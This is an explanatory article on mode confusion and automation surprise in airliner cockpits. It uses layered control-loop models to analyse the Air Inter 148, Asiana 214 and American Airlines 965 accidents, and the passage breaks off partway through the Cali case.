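# Mode Confusion and Automation Surprise on the Flight Deck as Breakdowns Between Control Layers

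## Control layers on an airliner's flight deck

In mode confusion, pilots believe the aircraft's automation is in one setting when it is in another. In an automation surprise, the automation does something the pilots did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. According to *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008), the most cited accident on the subject is the April 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 on approach to Nagoya, Japan, in which the crew and the autopilot took conflicting actions. Thailand's regulator, CAAT, was still warning in 2023, in its *Guidance Material for Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects*, that a crew can lose track of the mode in which the aircraft is operating.

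One way to explain such events is to treat a flight as several simultaneous control loops, some run by the pilots and some by the automation, and to look for which link between the loops failed. This requires some knowledge of the equipment.

### The automation and its displays

An autopilot moves the aircraft's control surfaces to hold a value, such as a heading or an altitude, or to follow a path. Autothrust (Boeing calls it autothrottle) sets engine power. The flight management system (FMS) is the computer one layer above both. It stores the route, with the altitude and speed limits along it, and sends them path and speed targets. Pilots type route changes into the FMS through a keypad and screen, which requires them to look down. For quick changes, they dial a heading, altitude, speed or rate of descent into the mode control panel, a panel of knobs and buttons.

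How the automation uses a dialled number depends on its mode. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold a chosen rate of descent. In flight level change mode, it does so to hold a chosen airspeed while the engines idle, and the rate of descent is whatever results. Boeing researchers quoted by Rosenkrans say a typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. Pilots can see the current modes on the flight mode annunciator, a strip on their main display. It typically shows engaged modes in green on the top line and armed modes, which will engage once some condition is met, in white below them.

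In its handbook on advanced cockpit equipment, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) breaks the use of an autopilot into steps. The pilot specifies the desired track, engages the function, checks on the annunciator that the selected modes engaged, and then checks that the aircraft follows the track. Two pilots share this work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, and the pilot monitoring checks it and takes on other tasks such as the radio. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular for airlines, states that the pilot flying "is always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off."

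That rule makes responsibility clear enough, but it doesn't specify which pilot or system is moving the elevator at a given second, or which one chose the speed the elevator is holding.

### Pilots and automation as one system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who founded the field of cognitive systems engineering, define a cognitive system as one that can control what it does. The University of St Andrews' *Cognitive Systems Engineering* explains that most living organisms and some machines meet this definition. Hollnagel and Woods call people and technology that exercise control together a joint cognitive system. On the flight deck, both pilots and the aircraft's automation form one such system, and together they control the flight.

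The choice of unit of analysis matters most when a task passes from one part of the system to another. If the autopilot disconnects, a study of the pilot alone would miss where the new task came from, and a study of the autopilot alone would miss where the task went. A study of the joint system would show the same task, such as holding the nose at a certain angle, passing from the autopilot to the pilot, and could examine whether the pilot had what was needed to continue it.

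In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) divide the work of automation into continuous control, such as an autopilot holding a value, and rules that start an action when certain conditions are met. The rules send set-points and control modes to the continuous controllers. Van Paassen and colleagues argue that human users have to do a third kind of work, reasoning about whether the action makes sense in the present situation, because designers fix the automation's goals in advance for the situations they anticipated.

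### Four loops that run at once

A feedback control loop compares what is happening with what should be happening and acts on the difference. Hollnagel (2024) illustrates this with James Watt's centrifugal governor of 1788, which regulated the flow of steam into an engine without an operator. Feedback can act only after an error appears, and it works badly when information about the error arrives late. Hollnagel notes that human performance also deteriorates under delay. Anticipation, or feedforward, avoids this delay by acting on a prediction before any error appears, but its performance depends on the accuracy of the prediction.

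Hollnagel and Woods's Extended Control Model (ECOM) has four such loops. An early version came out of a project on driving at the car maker Saab. In *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau write that earlier models of drivers and operators also had levels, but put control on one level at a time and then had to explain how it switched. A driver can hold the lane, overtake a lorry and watch the fuel at the same time, so the new model needed loops that ran in parallel and had to treat the driver and the car as one system.

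**Tracking** is the fastest loop. It uses feedback, taking a target value and the current measurement and producing movements of the controls. In a car, one cycle takes less than a second. A skilled person runs the loop with almost no attention. On an airliner, tracking includes both the autopilot moving the control surfaces and a pilot moving the stick or thrust levers.

**Regulating** carries out a task by setting the target values that tracking must hold and deciding who or what will track them. Its inputs are the plan and the results from tracking. Hollnagel and colleagues give it a span of a second to a minute. Their text describes it as mostly feedback with some anticipation, but their table labels it anticipatory and then lists both. On the flight deck, it includes dialling in a speed or heading, comparing the current values with the planned ones, and working through a procedure.

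**Monitoring** is a broader loop than its name suggests, since it makes the plan as well as checking progress against it. It takes in goals, and with them information about fuel, weather, position, traffic and clearances from air traffic control. Its output is a flight path and an order of tasks. In driving it runs for anything from ten minutes to the whole journey, by a mixture of feedback and anticipation. (It is a different thing from the pilot monitoring, which is a role. Both pilots contribute to the monitoring loop.)

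**Targeting** sets and revises goals, such as the destination, the runway, and whether safety or the schedule takes priority. Its input is a general sense of the situation and how it may develop. Targeting happens rarely, for minutes at a time, and mostly before the journey starts. Hollnagel and colleagues class it as anticipation because a driver judges progress towards a goal loosely, without a simple error signal. A crew is targeting when it thinks through what a missed approach with a damaged engine would involve.

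Tracking and regulating are the lower loops, and monitoring and targeting are the higher ones. Targets pass from the higher loops to the lower ones. For example, a new destination changes the plan, which changes the speeds and headings, which changes the movements of the controls. Results and disturbances pass up. When a car's safety system brakes one wheel, it disturbs tracking first, then regulating, and, if the disturbance is large enough, the driver's plan as well. Hollnagel and colleagues consider a joint system to be in effective control only if it is in control in all the loops at the same time.

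Their figures for the speed of each loop come from driving. The regulating and monitoring loops are probably slower on an airliner, since a descent takes about twenty minutes and overtaking a car takes a few seconds. The order of the loops and the heavy automation of the fastest one also apply to an airliner.

Hollnagel and Woods, who proposed the four layers, wrote in 2005 that assuming several layers is crucial to the approach but "the specific number of layers or loops is not." Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, tried three and five layers before their raters settled on four, and they later split planning into short-term and long-term. To suit pilots, they renamed targeting as goal setting and monitoring as planning, and added the glosses "task execution" to regulating and "action execution" to tracking. In their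 simulator flights, crews whose activity moved often between the layers tended to get better marks from industry experts.

That leaves room for disagreement about which layer an activity belongs to. Woltjer and colleagues put an instruction to turn immediately to a heading under regulating, but a clearance for a whole arrival route under monitoring. An analyst who wants to identify the link that broke in an accident therefore has to say what was passing over it at the time, as well as naming it.

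### How well a crew is in control

ECOM locates activity in a loop and gives no verdict on its quality. For that Hollnagel had an earlier scheme, the Contextual Control Model (COCOM). At its centre is a cycle in which a crew's understanding leads to action, the action and outside events together change the situation, and feedback about the change corrects the understanding. COCOM then grades how well the cycle is working. Hollnagel called the four grades "control modes", an unlucky choice of words for aviation, since they have nothing to do with the modes of an autopilot. Woltjer and colleagues summarise the criteria like this:

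| Grade of control | Number of goals | Time available, as the crew see it | Evaluation of outcome | Choice of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | From models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | From plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | From habit and association |
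| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

The time in the third column is subjective, so two crews with the same fuel and the same distance to run can be in different rows. A crew can move up a row by gaining time, for example by asking the controller for a longer route to the runway. A crew can also move down, as far as scrambled control, where the next action is close to random.

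The grades depend on judgement. Woltjer and colleagues had two raters assess the available time, the evaluation and the choice of action. They dropped the number of goals as a primary indicator because they found it hard to determine in practice.

### One descent flown three ways

An airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet when air traffic control clears the crew to cross a waypoint at 10,000 feet, so the aircraft has to lose 25,000 feet. A common rule of thumb allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, which puts the start of the descent 75 miles before the waypoint. At a ground speed of 420 knots, or seven miles a minute, the descent takes just under eleven minutes and requires a rate of about 2,300 feet per minute.

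| Loop | By hand | Autopilot in a selected mode | FMS managing the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Pilot flying | Autopilot and autothrust | Autopilot and autothrust |
| Regulating | Pilot flying | Pilots, through the mode control panel | FMS, within limits that the pilots set |
| Monitoring | Both pilots | Both pilots | FMS computes the path; pilots supply the data and check it |
| Targeting | Pilots | Pilots | Pilots |

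Crews seldom fly this part of a flight by hand, but doing so shows the control loops most clearly. The calculation above is monitoring. Its result, 2,300 feet per minute, passes down to regulating, where the pilot flying chooses a nose attitude and a power setting that should produce that rate. Tracking is the small corrections that hold the nose there. Suppose a tailwind then raises the ground speed to 480 knots. The same 75 miles would take only 9.4 minutes and require nearly 2,700 feet per minute. The pilots see the distance shrinking too fast for the altitude and work out a new rate, and the pilot flying lowers the nose. Information about the wind has passed up through the loops and a new target has come back down, all through two people who can talk to each other. Even manual flight involves some automation, because on most Airbus aircraft and on the Boeing 777 and 787 a control system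 between the pilot's hand and the control surfaces damps out gusts.

**In a selected mode**, the pilots dial 10,000 feet into the altitude window, choose vertical speed mode and set 2,300 feet per minute. The autopilot holds that rate and autothrust controls the speed. The automation now does the tracking, while the pilots still do the regulating, using knobs instead of the stick. They also still do the tailwind calculation, because the autopilot will hold 2,300 feet per minute whether or not that rate meets the restriction.

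The automation also takes over a small part of regulating. Near the altitude the crew has selected, the autopilot switches by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off. This is an indirect mode change, one that the automation makes without a direct command from the crew.

In selected modes, the crew must enter every restriction from the plan on the panel themselves, and crews sometimes miss one. Rosenkrans reprints a February 2007 report by the captain of a Boeing 757 who had received an approach clearance at 10,000 feet. The approach required the aircraft to stay at or above 10,000 feet until it passed an intersection called ATANE. The first officer dialled in 6,100 feet and chose flight level change mode, which does not use such restrictions. The captain, who was busy checking the FMS programming, noticed the descent at about 9,400 feet, slightly short of the intersection, and told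 the first officer to pull up. Both lower loops had worked as set, but the restriction was in the plan, in the monitoring loop, and nobody had entered it as an altitude for the autopilot.

In the third case, the pilots enter the crossing restriction in the FMS and engage its vertical navigation function, VNAV, so that the FMS manages the path. *A Cognitive Engineering Analysis of the Vertical Navigation (VNAV) Function* (Sherry, Feary and colleagues, 2001) analyses one such function. The FMS computes a path from a model of the aircraft's performance and the limits in the arrival procedure. It then chooses from sixteen possible altitude targets and twenty-six possible speed targets, and selects the modes that the autopilot and autothrust use to reach them. The aircraft still won't descend below the altitude set in the pilots' window. If the pilots set that altitude below a restriction in the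 flight plan, however, VNAV levels the aircraft at the restriction. If the crew of the 757 had been descending in VNAV with the ATANE limit in the flight plan, setting 6,100 feet would normally have done no harm.

The automation has taken over regulating and much of the monitoring. The pilots remain responsible for the goals, the data the FMS uses, and checking. The effects of the pilots' own controls also depend on the automation mode. In a flight level change descent, the autopilot controls speed by pitching the nose up or down, so extending the airbrakes lowers the nose and steepens the descent. On a VNAV path, the autopilot holds the path instead, so extending the airbrakes slows the aircraft without changing its rate of descent. Sherry and colleagues report that this confuses pilots who extend the airbrakes because a controller has asked them to descend faster.

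VNAV can also leave the path on its own. When the speed rises past a threshold, typically 20 knots above the path speed, VNAV switches to a mode that gives priority to speed. Cockpit displays of the time generally did not show this threshold.

In a survey of 203 pilots at a large US airline that Sherry and colleagues cite, 73% used VNAV in the climb, 20% in the descent and 5% on the approach. The main explanation given fits the control loops rather well: air traffic controllers issue instructions for the next minute or two, which enter at the regulating loop, whereas the FMS follows a plan that the crew laid down in advance. After each new instruction, the crew must either rewrite the plan on the keypad or abandon it using the panel. The survey is old, and usage may well have changed as controllers and airlines adapted their procedures.

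### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Rosenkrans reports that researchers have described mode confusion in two ways. Either the crew act on a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in, or they know the mode but do not fully understand what the automation does in it. The first description is the useful one because it identifies a specific mismatch between the loops, with the pilots regulating for one mode while the automation tracks in another. A pilot who dials in a number such as 2,300 then intends one thing while the autopilot does another. The annunciator is there to correct this, but in Boeing's research pilots missed 30 to 40% of the changes on it.

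Pilots who know which mode is active but misjudge how it will behave are likely to experience an automation surprise, a broader term than mode confusion. UC San Diego's *Understanding Autoflight* reproduces a passage in which a 1990s FAA human factors team says it frequently heard about such "surprises" from the industry. Mode confusion is a state that can go unnoticed for minutes, and a surprise is often the event that reveals it. Surprises can also happen without mode confusion, for instance when a sensor has failed or the FMS is using data that the pilots cannot see.

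Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, asked 202 airline pilots to explain incidents in which properly working automation did something unexpected, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. Each pilot saw three of the five incidents. When the autopilot turned too late onto the radio beam leading to the runway, 83% of pilots gave only sound explanations. The share was just under half for two incidents involving the autopilot's mode logic, 29% for a late change of runway in the FMS, and 21% for a VNAV descent that missed its restrictions. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 19% to 86%, which seems to come from counts of pilots mistakenly reported as percentages.) Neither flight hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted how well pilots did.

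The ranking seems to follow the order of the control loops in the descent example, with fewer pilots able to explain the automation's behavior when it had taken over a higher loop. Five incidents are weak evidence for a general rule, and answering a questionnaire is very different from flying. But Mauro and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation. A pilot flying by hand would overshoot the beam for the same reason as the autopilot, whereas nothing in manual flying resembles the way an FMS stores and joins up a route.

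Mauro and colleagues conclude that for every mode a pilot must understand what the automation is controlling, which data it is using, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches or fails to reach them. A crew's error about each of these disrupts a different part of the joint system.

- A wrong mode breaks the link between regulating and tracking. The crew set values for one mode, and the automation applies them in another.
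- A wrong target comes down from the plan. Someone enters the wrong waypoint or altitude, and the lower loops hold it with great precision.
- False data corrupt what passes upward. A faulty sensor reports a height or an angle that the aircraft does not have, the automation corrects an error that does not exist, and the correction creates a real one.
- A sudden return of control takes the lower loops away from the automation altogether. The pilots, who a moment earlier were only checking, have to start tracking by hand while they are still working out what has happened to the higher loops.

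## How the crew and the automation come to be in different modes

A mode error can begin with a correct plan. The crew work out the right figure for a descent, and one of them dials it in with a different mode in mind from the one engaged. The autopilot applies the number under the engaged mode and accurately flies a descent the crew did not intend.

The mode mismatch is hard to notice because the usual confirmations still look normal. The window shows the number the pilot meant to enter, no warning sounds, and the measured value stays very close to the target. The only discrepancy is between the flight path and the plan. It reaches the monitoring loop when someone reads the annunciator or compares the aircraft's height with the distance flown.

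Mode awareness is a crew's grasp of what the automation is doing in its present mode and what it will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who did much of the work on it, called in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993) for a revision of the older concept of mode error because automation was increasing. In the older sense, a mode error is an action that would have been right in another mode, such as typing a command into a text editor that is inserting text. An autopilot can also change its own mode, so a crew can be wrong about the mode without having touched anything.

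Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, pilots have gaps in their understanding of it, and feedback about its present and future behavior is weak. They also found that crews generally notice the problem from the aircraft's behavior, and seldom from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies past the point where the descent should have begun. Similarly, in 149 of the 234 surprises that Trippe and Mauro (2015) analysed from incident reports in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, the speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed.

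### A machine with two modes

The effect of an indirect mode change, such as the automatic level-off at a selected altitude, shows up in a very small model. Suppose an autopilot has only two vertical modes, vertical speed and altitude hold. (Real autopilots have more modes, including one for the transition between these two, and the details differ by type.)

```
                   aircraft nears the selected altitude
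                   (indirect: no command from the pilot)
                 ---------------------------------------->
 VERTICAL SPEED                                             ALTITUDE HOLD
                 <----------------------------------------
                   pilot engages vertical speed mode
```

Suppose the pilot instead relies on one simpler rule, that the aircraft goes to the altitude set in one window at the rate set in the other. The aircraft starts at 14,000 feet.

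| Step | What happens | Actual mode | Pilot's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pilot sets 10,000 feet and a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, and engages vertical speed mode | Vertical speed | Descends | Descends |
| 2 | Aircraft nears 10,000 feet | Altitude hold | Levels off | Levels off |
| 3 | Controller clears the aircraft to 8,000 feet; pilot sets 8,000 | Altitude hold | Descends at 1,500 feet per minute | Stays at 10,000 feet |

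The pilot's understanding of the autopilot's mode becomes wrong at step 2, but the aircraft does what the pilot expects until step 3. The annunciator also changes at step 2, when the pilot has no particular reason to look at it. A pilot could use the simpler rule for years and be right most of the time, which is presumably why such rules persist.

Formal methods make this comparison systematic. An analyst models the machine as a set of modes and the events that change them, models the user's understanding of the machine in the same way, and runs both models on the same events. Any sequence that leads the two models to different predictions is a potential surprise. A three-step sequence is easy to check by hand, but a real autopilot has far too many combinations. The computer scientist John Rushby has therefore used model checkers, programs that explore every combination a system can reach.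 Nancy Leveson's group has searched software specifications for features likely to cause confusion, such as indirect mode changes. Asaf Degani's version also includes the controls and displays, to check whether they give the user enough information to tell the modes apart.

Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe how Degani once set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. He then took an exit that ran downhill and up again to a curve at a busy intersection, and lifted his foot to let the car slow down. Just below 40, the cruise control became active again and the car lurched forward. He lost control, though luckily no other cars were there.

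Andre and Degani's model of the system has five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic, and only one change between levels is automatic. If the driver has been overriding the cruise control with the pedal, it takes over when the speed falls to the set value. In the car, the switches were in the same position whether the driver was overriding an engaged cruise control or had merely turned the system on without setting a speed. When the driver lifts his foot, the car jolts at 40 in the first case and keeps slowing in the second. They conclude that even a driver with a complete and accurate understanding of the system could not tell from the controls which would happen. The driver needed an indicator light, whereas the pilot in the two-mode example needed a better understanding of the autopilot.

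Andre and Degani required the driver to be able to work out the state from the display alone, without remembering earlier actions. This standard is strict but seems reasonable, since a driver may have forgotten those actions after ten uneventful miles. The method's larger weakness is that someone has to write down the user's understanding of the system for the comparison, and a pilot's understanding is much harder to write down than software. The comparison also lists possible mismatches without estimating how often crews will encounter them.

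### Air Inter 148: an angle entered as a rate

On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter 148, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg, hit a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) drew on the work of several psychologists, including Hollnagel and Woods.

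The captain had wanted to fly a precision approach to the opposite end of the runway, but this would have meant waiting for departing traffic. He instead accepted an approach in which radio beacons gave direction and distance, but the crew had to manage the descent themselves. The chart showed a slope of 5.5%, which he converted in his briefing to an angle of 3.3 degrees.

Pilots used the same knob and display window on the A320's panel to command a descent in two ways. In flight path angle mode, the pilot set the slope in degrees, and 3.3 degrees appeared as 3.3. In vertical speed mode, the pilot set a rate, and the window showed only its first two digits, so 3,300 feet per minute appeared as 33. A single button switched between these modes and also switched lateral control between track and heading. The commission found that the autopilot was almost certainly in heading and vertical speed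 mode throughout the final turn and the descent.

The rate of descent for a given slope is the ground speed multiplied by the tangent of the angle. One knot is about 101 feet per minute, and the tangent of 3.3 degrees is 0.058. Shortly before the descent, the aircraft's ground speed was about 170 knots, so a 3.3-degree path required about 990 feet per minute. At a more typical approach speed of 145 knots, the same path would have required about 850, and the commission used 800 as its reference. The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute, which at 170 knots is a slope of nearly 11 degrees.

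The coincidence of the two numbers makes the explanation look settled, and accounts of the accident often treat it that way. The commission was more careful. It kept three hypotheses:

- The crew set 3.3 in the belief that the autopilot was in flight path angle mode. They had forgotten to change the mode, or had pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude display to metres. The commission called this "quite probable".
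- The crew knew that the autopilot was in vertical speed mode, but the captain set 33 mechanically because it was the figure from his briefing. The commission called this "quite probable" too.
- The panel malfunctioned, either because the mode button failed or because the selected value became corrupted on its way to the autopilot. The commission thought this "not very probable". One panel in Air Inter's fleet did develop a fault of the second kind eight months later.

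The commission could not decide between them partly because the aircraft's recorders did not store the values that the pilots selected.

Only the first hypothesis is mode confusion in the strict sense, but the first two are nearly the same accident in terms of the control loops. In both, the monitoring loop produced a correct target, an angle, and the regulating loop passed it on as a number without a unit, which the tracking loop treated as a rate. A more prominent mode label might have helped a crew who were wrong about the mode, but it would have done little for a captain who knew the mode and was copying a number from memory. A window showing all four digits might have helped in both cases.

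The panel made the mistake easy because its digits were three times as large as the label that gave the mode, and the mode button was some distance from the knob. The commission reasoned that a pilot interrupted between changing the mode and turning the knob could forget the mode change, and that a pilot short of time would skip it anyway, because turning and pulling the knob was enough to start a descent. Air Inter's procedure required the crew to select track and flight path angle before the final turn. The commission thought the captain might have put this off because the controller was giving him headings to fly. In that case, the controller's instructions, which entered at the regulating loop, would have kept the panel in the mode suited to headings, and the crew would have had to remember to change it when they were busiest.

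The whole descent took 58 seconds.

| Seconds after the descent began | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Crew start the descent from 5,000 feet, 11.2 nautical miles from the beacon |
| 17 | Landing gear locks down; by now the vertical speed pointer is at the end of its scale and amber |
| 26 | Aircraft passes below the planned path |
| 30 | Captain notices a speed of 192 knots and extends the airbrakes |
| 40 | Aircraft passes 9 miles from the beacon, about 550 feet below the minimum height there; neither pilot calls the height |
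| 42 | Captain remarks that they will have to watch that it doesn't descend; co-pilot reports that they are on the inbound course |
| 57 | Automatic voice calls "two hundred" feet above the ground |
| 58 | Impact |

The regulating loop failed first, passing the tracking loop a value in the wrong units. The monitoring loop should have caught the error by comparing height with distance, and the captain had briefed the heights for 9 and 7 miles, but the first of those checks was due only 18 seconds before impact. A faster cue was available in the regulating loop, where a pilot compares the rate of descent with the rate the plan requires. The vertical speed pointer was amber and against its stop for about 40 seconds.

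Both pilots were busy with the lateral path. The captain had turned too tightly, and the co-pilot correctly told him so twice. The commission noted that neither pilot mentioned the rate of descent, and inferred that they had almost completely stopped checking the vertical profile once the descent had begun. The captain noticed the rising speed and extended the airbrakes to reduce it, but did not ask why the aircraft was accelerating with its engines at idle.

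Inexperience probably played a part. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot about 60, and the commission cited research suggesting that pilots need some 800 hours on such an aircraft before they clearly understand the limits of their knowledge. The commission wrote that it could not show that the panel's layout caused the error. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* quotes the commission's conclusion that the design could nevertheless have contributed to the accident.

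### Asiana 214: a speed that nobody was holding

Asiana Airlines Flight 214 involved an indirect mode change. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco International Airport in good weather on 6 July 2013, and three of its 291 passengers died. The pilot flying was a captain learning to fly the 777, and the pilot monitoring, in the right seat, was his instructor.

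The crew of Asiana Airlines 214 were too high on a visual approach. At about 1,600 feet, the pilot flying selected flight level change mode to descend faster. In that mode the autopilot flies towards the altitude in the panel window, which the crew had already set to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, so the automation started a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and lowered the nose. Pulling the levers back switched the autothrust to HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control speed. According to Code7700's *Case Study Asiana Airlines 214*, a pilot-training page, the crew had by then "made a few automation mistakes" that the autothrust would no longer correct.

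The autothrust on this approach can be modeled as having two modes. In one it moves the levers to hold the selected speed, and in HOLD it leaves them alone. A pilot who believes the autothrust always controls the speed has a mental model with only one mode. Degani's cruise control had become active when he thought he was driving by hand, whereas on the 777 the function the pilot was relying on had become inactive, although the selected speed was still displayed in its window.

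After the change, the pilot flying was tracking pitch by hand and nobody was tracking speed. While the tracking loop at Strasbourg had accurately held a wrong value, here the regulating loop had assigned speed to a component that had stopped controlling it. With the engines at idle, the aircraft slowed further each time the pilot raised the nose to stay on the path.

For a short time the approach looked normal. Flight Safety Foundation says the indications crews typically use to judge an approach were deceptive, since the crew did not recognise that the speed was falling rapidly. As the speed fell from too fast to too slow, it passed through the correct value, so a pilot who checked at that moment would have seen the right number. But the thrust levers were already at idle and the rate of descent was already too high.

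AIN's *Asiana 214* describes the end of the sequence. As the rate of descent reached 1,500 feet per minute, the instructor said only "sink rate". The aircraft went below the glidepath while the pilot flying kept pulling the nose up. The speed fell to 15 knots below the landing reference speed and continued to drop. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. Seven seconds before impact, the instructor advanced the thrust levers just as the control column began to shake to warn of a stall. He called for a go-around, but the aircraft no longer had the performance to fly one. Preliminary figures in Scientific American's *Asiana Airlines Investigation Sets Its Sights on Safety Equipment, Pilot Behavior* put the speed about 35 knots below a target of about 135.

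The NTSB's probable cause consisted of four failures by the crew: they mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally deactivated automatic airspeed control, they monitored airspeed inadequately, and they delayed the go-around after they knew the approach was out of tolerance. The first contributing factor was the complexity of the autothrust and autopilot systems, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described inadequately. The board evidently did not think the mode logic excused the crew. The first failure was one of ordinary descent management and came before any confusion over modes. An account of the accident that began with HOLD would therefore omit why the pilot selected another mode.

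Regulating, the loop in which a pilot compares the current speed with the selected one every few seconds, should have revealed the missing speed control. Monitoring the descent rate and the position relative to the glidepath was the next chance to notice it. The pilots' main displays showed the airspeed falling and the annunciator reading HOLD. The thrust levers, which on a 777 move when the autothrust changes the power, had also stopped moving under the pilot's hand.

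### What the loops add to "the pilots did not monitor"

The phrase is partly wrong for Strasbourg. Both pilots were watching the lateral path closely, and the co-pilot's advice about it was good. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's commission pointed out that nobody can fly a complex system without some trust in it, because they would otherwise have to check everything continuously. Trust therefore determines how often pilots check each thing. The captain was wary of the A320 in general but seems to have trusted the basic autopilot modes, which resembled those on his previous aircraft. The first planned check of height against distance came 40 seconds into a 58-second descent. A crew relying on the monitoring loop alone would have had 18 seconds to notice the error, understand it and pull up, so the crew had to catch it in the regulating loop.

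The captain monitored the speed, saw that it was wrong and corrected it with the airbrakes. Treating this symptom in the lower control loops also removed some of the evidence that the plan was failing. He needed to ask what the speed implied about the descent, and checking it more often would not have helped.

When the autothrust is holding the speed, pilots usually check it only as a backup, and an occasional look is enough. At San Francisco, the autothrust stopped controlling speed once it was in HOLD, so the crew's occasional look was the only speed control left. They were still monitoring with habits suited to an autothrust that was holding the speed.

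In the last seconds of the approach, though, the layered account adds very little. The speed was low, the aircraft was below the glidepath, and the displays showed both. Saying that the monitoring loop failed to detect this repeats the NTSB's finding that the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately, and neither explains why two pilots missed it. The layered account also doesn't explain why no one called out the height at 9 miles from the Strasbourg beacon. An explanation would have to come from attention, workload or the relations between the pilots, which ECOM does not describe.

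The decision to go around belongs to the targeting loop because it means giving up the goal of landing. A crew can know that the speed is low and still delay going around because they are trying to save the approach. The NTSB's third and fourth findings are therefore failures in different loops, and training pilots to check airspeed more often addresses only the third.

Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers who know the outcome will always wonder how a crew could have missed the critical piece of information. Reviewers who assign the miss to a particular control loop still have the benefit of hindsight. In both accidents, the cue that now looks decisive was one of many, and the crews were using the others to solve a real problem, the turn at Strasbourg and the height at San Francisco.

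## Wrong targets entered in the flight management system

A crew can engage the right mode and still send the aircraft to the wrong place. At Strasbourg the plan was sound, but the autopilot applied a different unit to the number than the crew intended. When the error is in the plan itself, the lower control loops receive a valid but wrong target and fly the aircraft to it.

### From a typed name to a turn

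The FMS holds a database of radio beacons, runways and other waypoints, each with an identifier and coordinates. When a pilot types an identifier, the map display shows a proposed path to that point as a dashed white line. When the pilot presses an execute key, the line turns solid magenta and the autopilot steers along it in lateral navigation mode (LNAV). The pilot chooses the waypoint in the monitoring loop, and the automation then runs both lower loops.

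At Strasbourg, comparing the flight path with the plan would have exposed the error. When a wrong target has been entered in the FMS, that check fails if the pilots take the plan from the FMS, which has no record of what they intended. The aircraft accurately follows the displayed path, which makes the wrong path look correct.

The FMS catches some mistakes. Sarter and Woods surveyed Boeing 737-300 pilots and received 54 reports about data entry, mostly about inputs that the FMS had refused. The airline was flying three versions of the software, which required different formats, and pilots complained that the message "Invalid Entry" did not help them find the right one. These refusals took time to resolve and contributed to some altitude violations, but the crew learned of them at once. By contrast, the FMS accepts an entry that is in the right format but names the wrong place.

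### American Airlines 965

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, hit a mountain ridge north-east of Cali, Colombia, in clear weather. Four of the 163 people on board survived. The Colombian aviation authority's *Cali Accident Report* (Aeronautica Civil, 1996) found no fault in the aircraft.

Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet, and its controllers had no radar. The flight had left Miami almost two hours late, and the captain wanted to hurry, apparently to avoid cutting into the cabin crew's rest. The first officer was flying. The crew expected to pass the airport and land heading north on runway 01, as nearly all the airline's flights did, and that approach was already in the FMS.

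| Local time | Event | What the crew were working on |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:59 | Controller clears the flight to the Cali beacon and asks for a report at Tulua, a beacon on the way | Route |
| 21:35:28 | Captain says he has entered a direct course to Cali | Route |
| 21:36:31 | Controller offers runway 19, straight ahead; the pilots agree to it in a four-second exchange | Goal |
| 21:37:29 | Captain asks to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon near the runway | Route |
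| 21:37 | Past Tulua, the aircraft starts a left turn and then flies roughly east for about a minute | Approach chart and position |
| 21:38:49 | First officer asks where they are; captain does not know | Position |
| 21:39:30 | Pilots discuss which way to turn, and the captain decides on right | Position |
| 21:40:01 | Captain reports 38 miles north of Cali and asks whether to go to Tulua | Position |
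| 21:40:40 | Captain cannot get Tulua and offers to put it in the FMS | Computer |
| 21:40:56 | Captain suggests going direct to Rozo and says he will enter it | Computer |
| 21:41:15 | Ground proximity warning sounds | Escape |
| 21:41:28 | Recording ends | |

The captain's first entry, made before anyone typed the wrong letter, was a direct course to Cali, which was how he had understood the clearance. In that version of the software, executing a direct course deleted every waypoint in between, including Tulua. The controller had no radar and was relying on the crew to report passing Tulua so that he would know where they were.

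The wrong turn came from entering the identifier R in the FMS. The approach chart gave R as the identifier for Rozo, but typing it into the FMS produced a list of 12 beacons, with the nearest at the top. One of the pilots selected the top entry, which Aeronautica Civil called a logical assumption. That entry was Romeo, a beacon in Bogotá with the same identifier and radio frequency as Rozo. The database could not hold two beacons in one country under the same identifier. Jeppesen Sanderson, which supplied the database and had also printed the chart, had therefore given R to Romeo, which served the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name.

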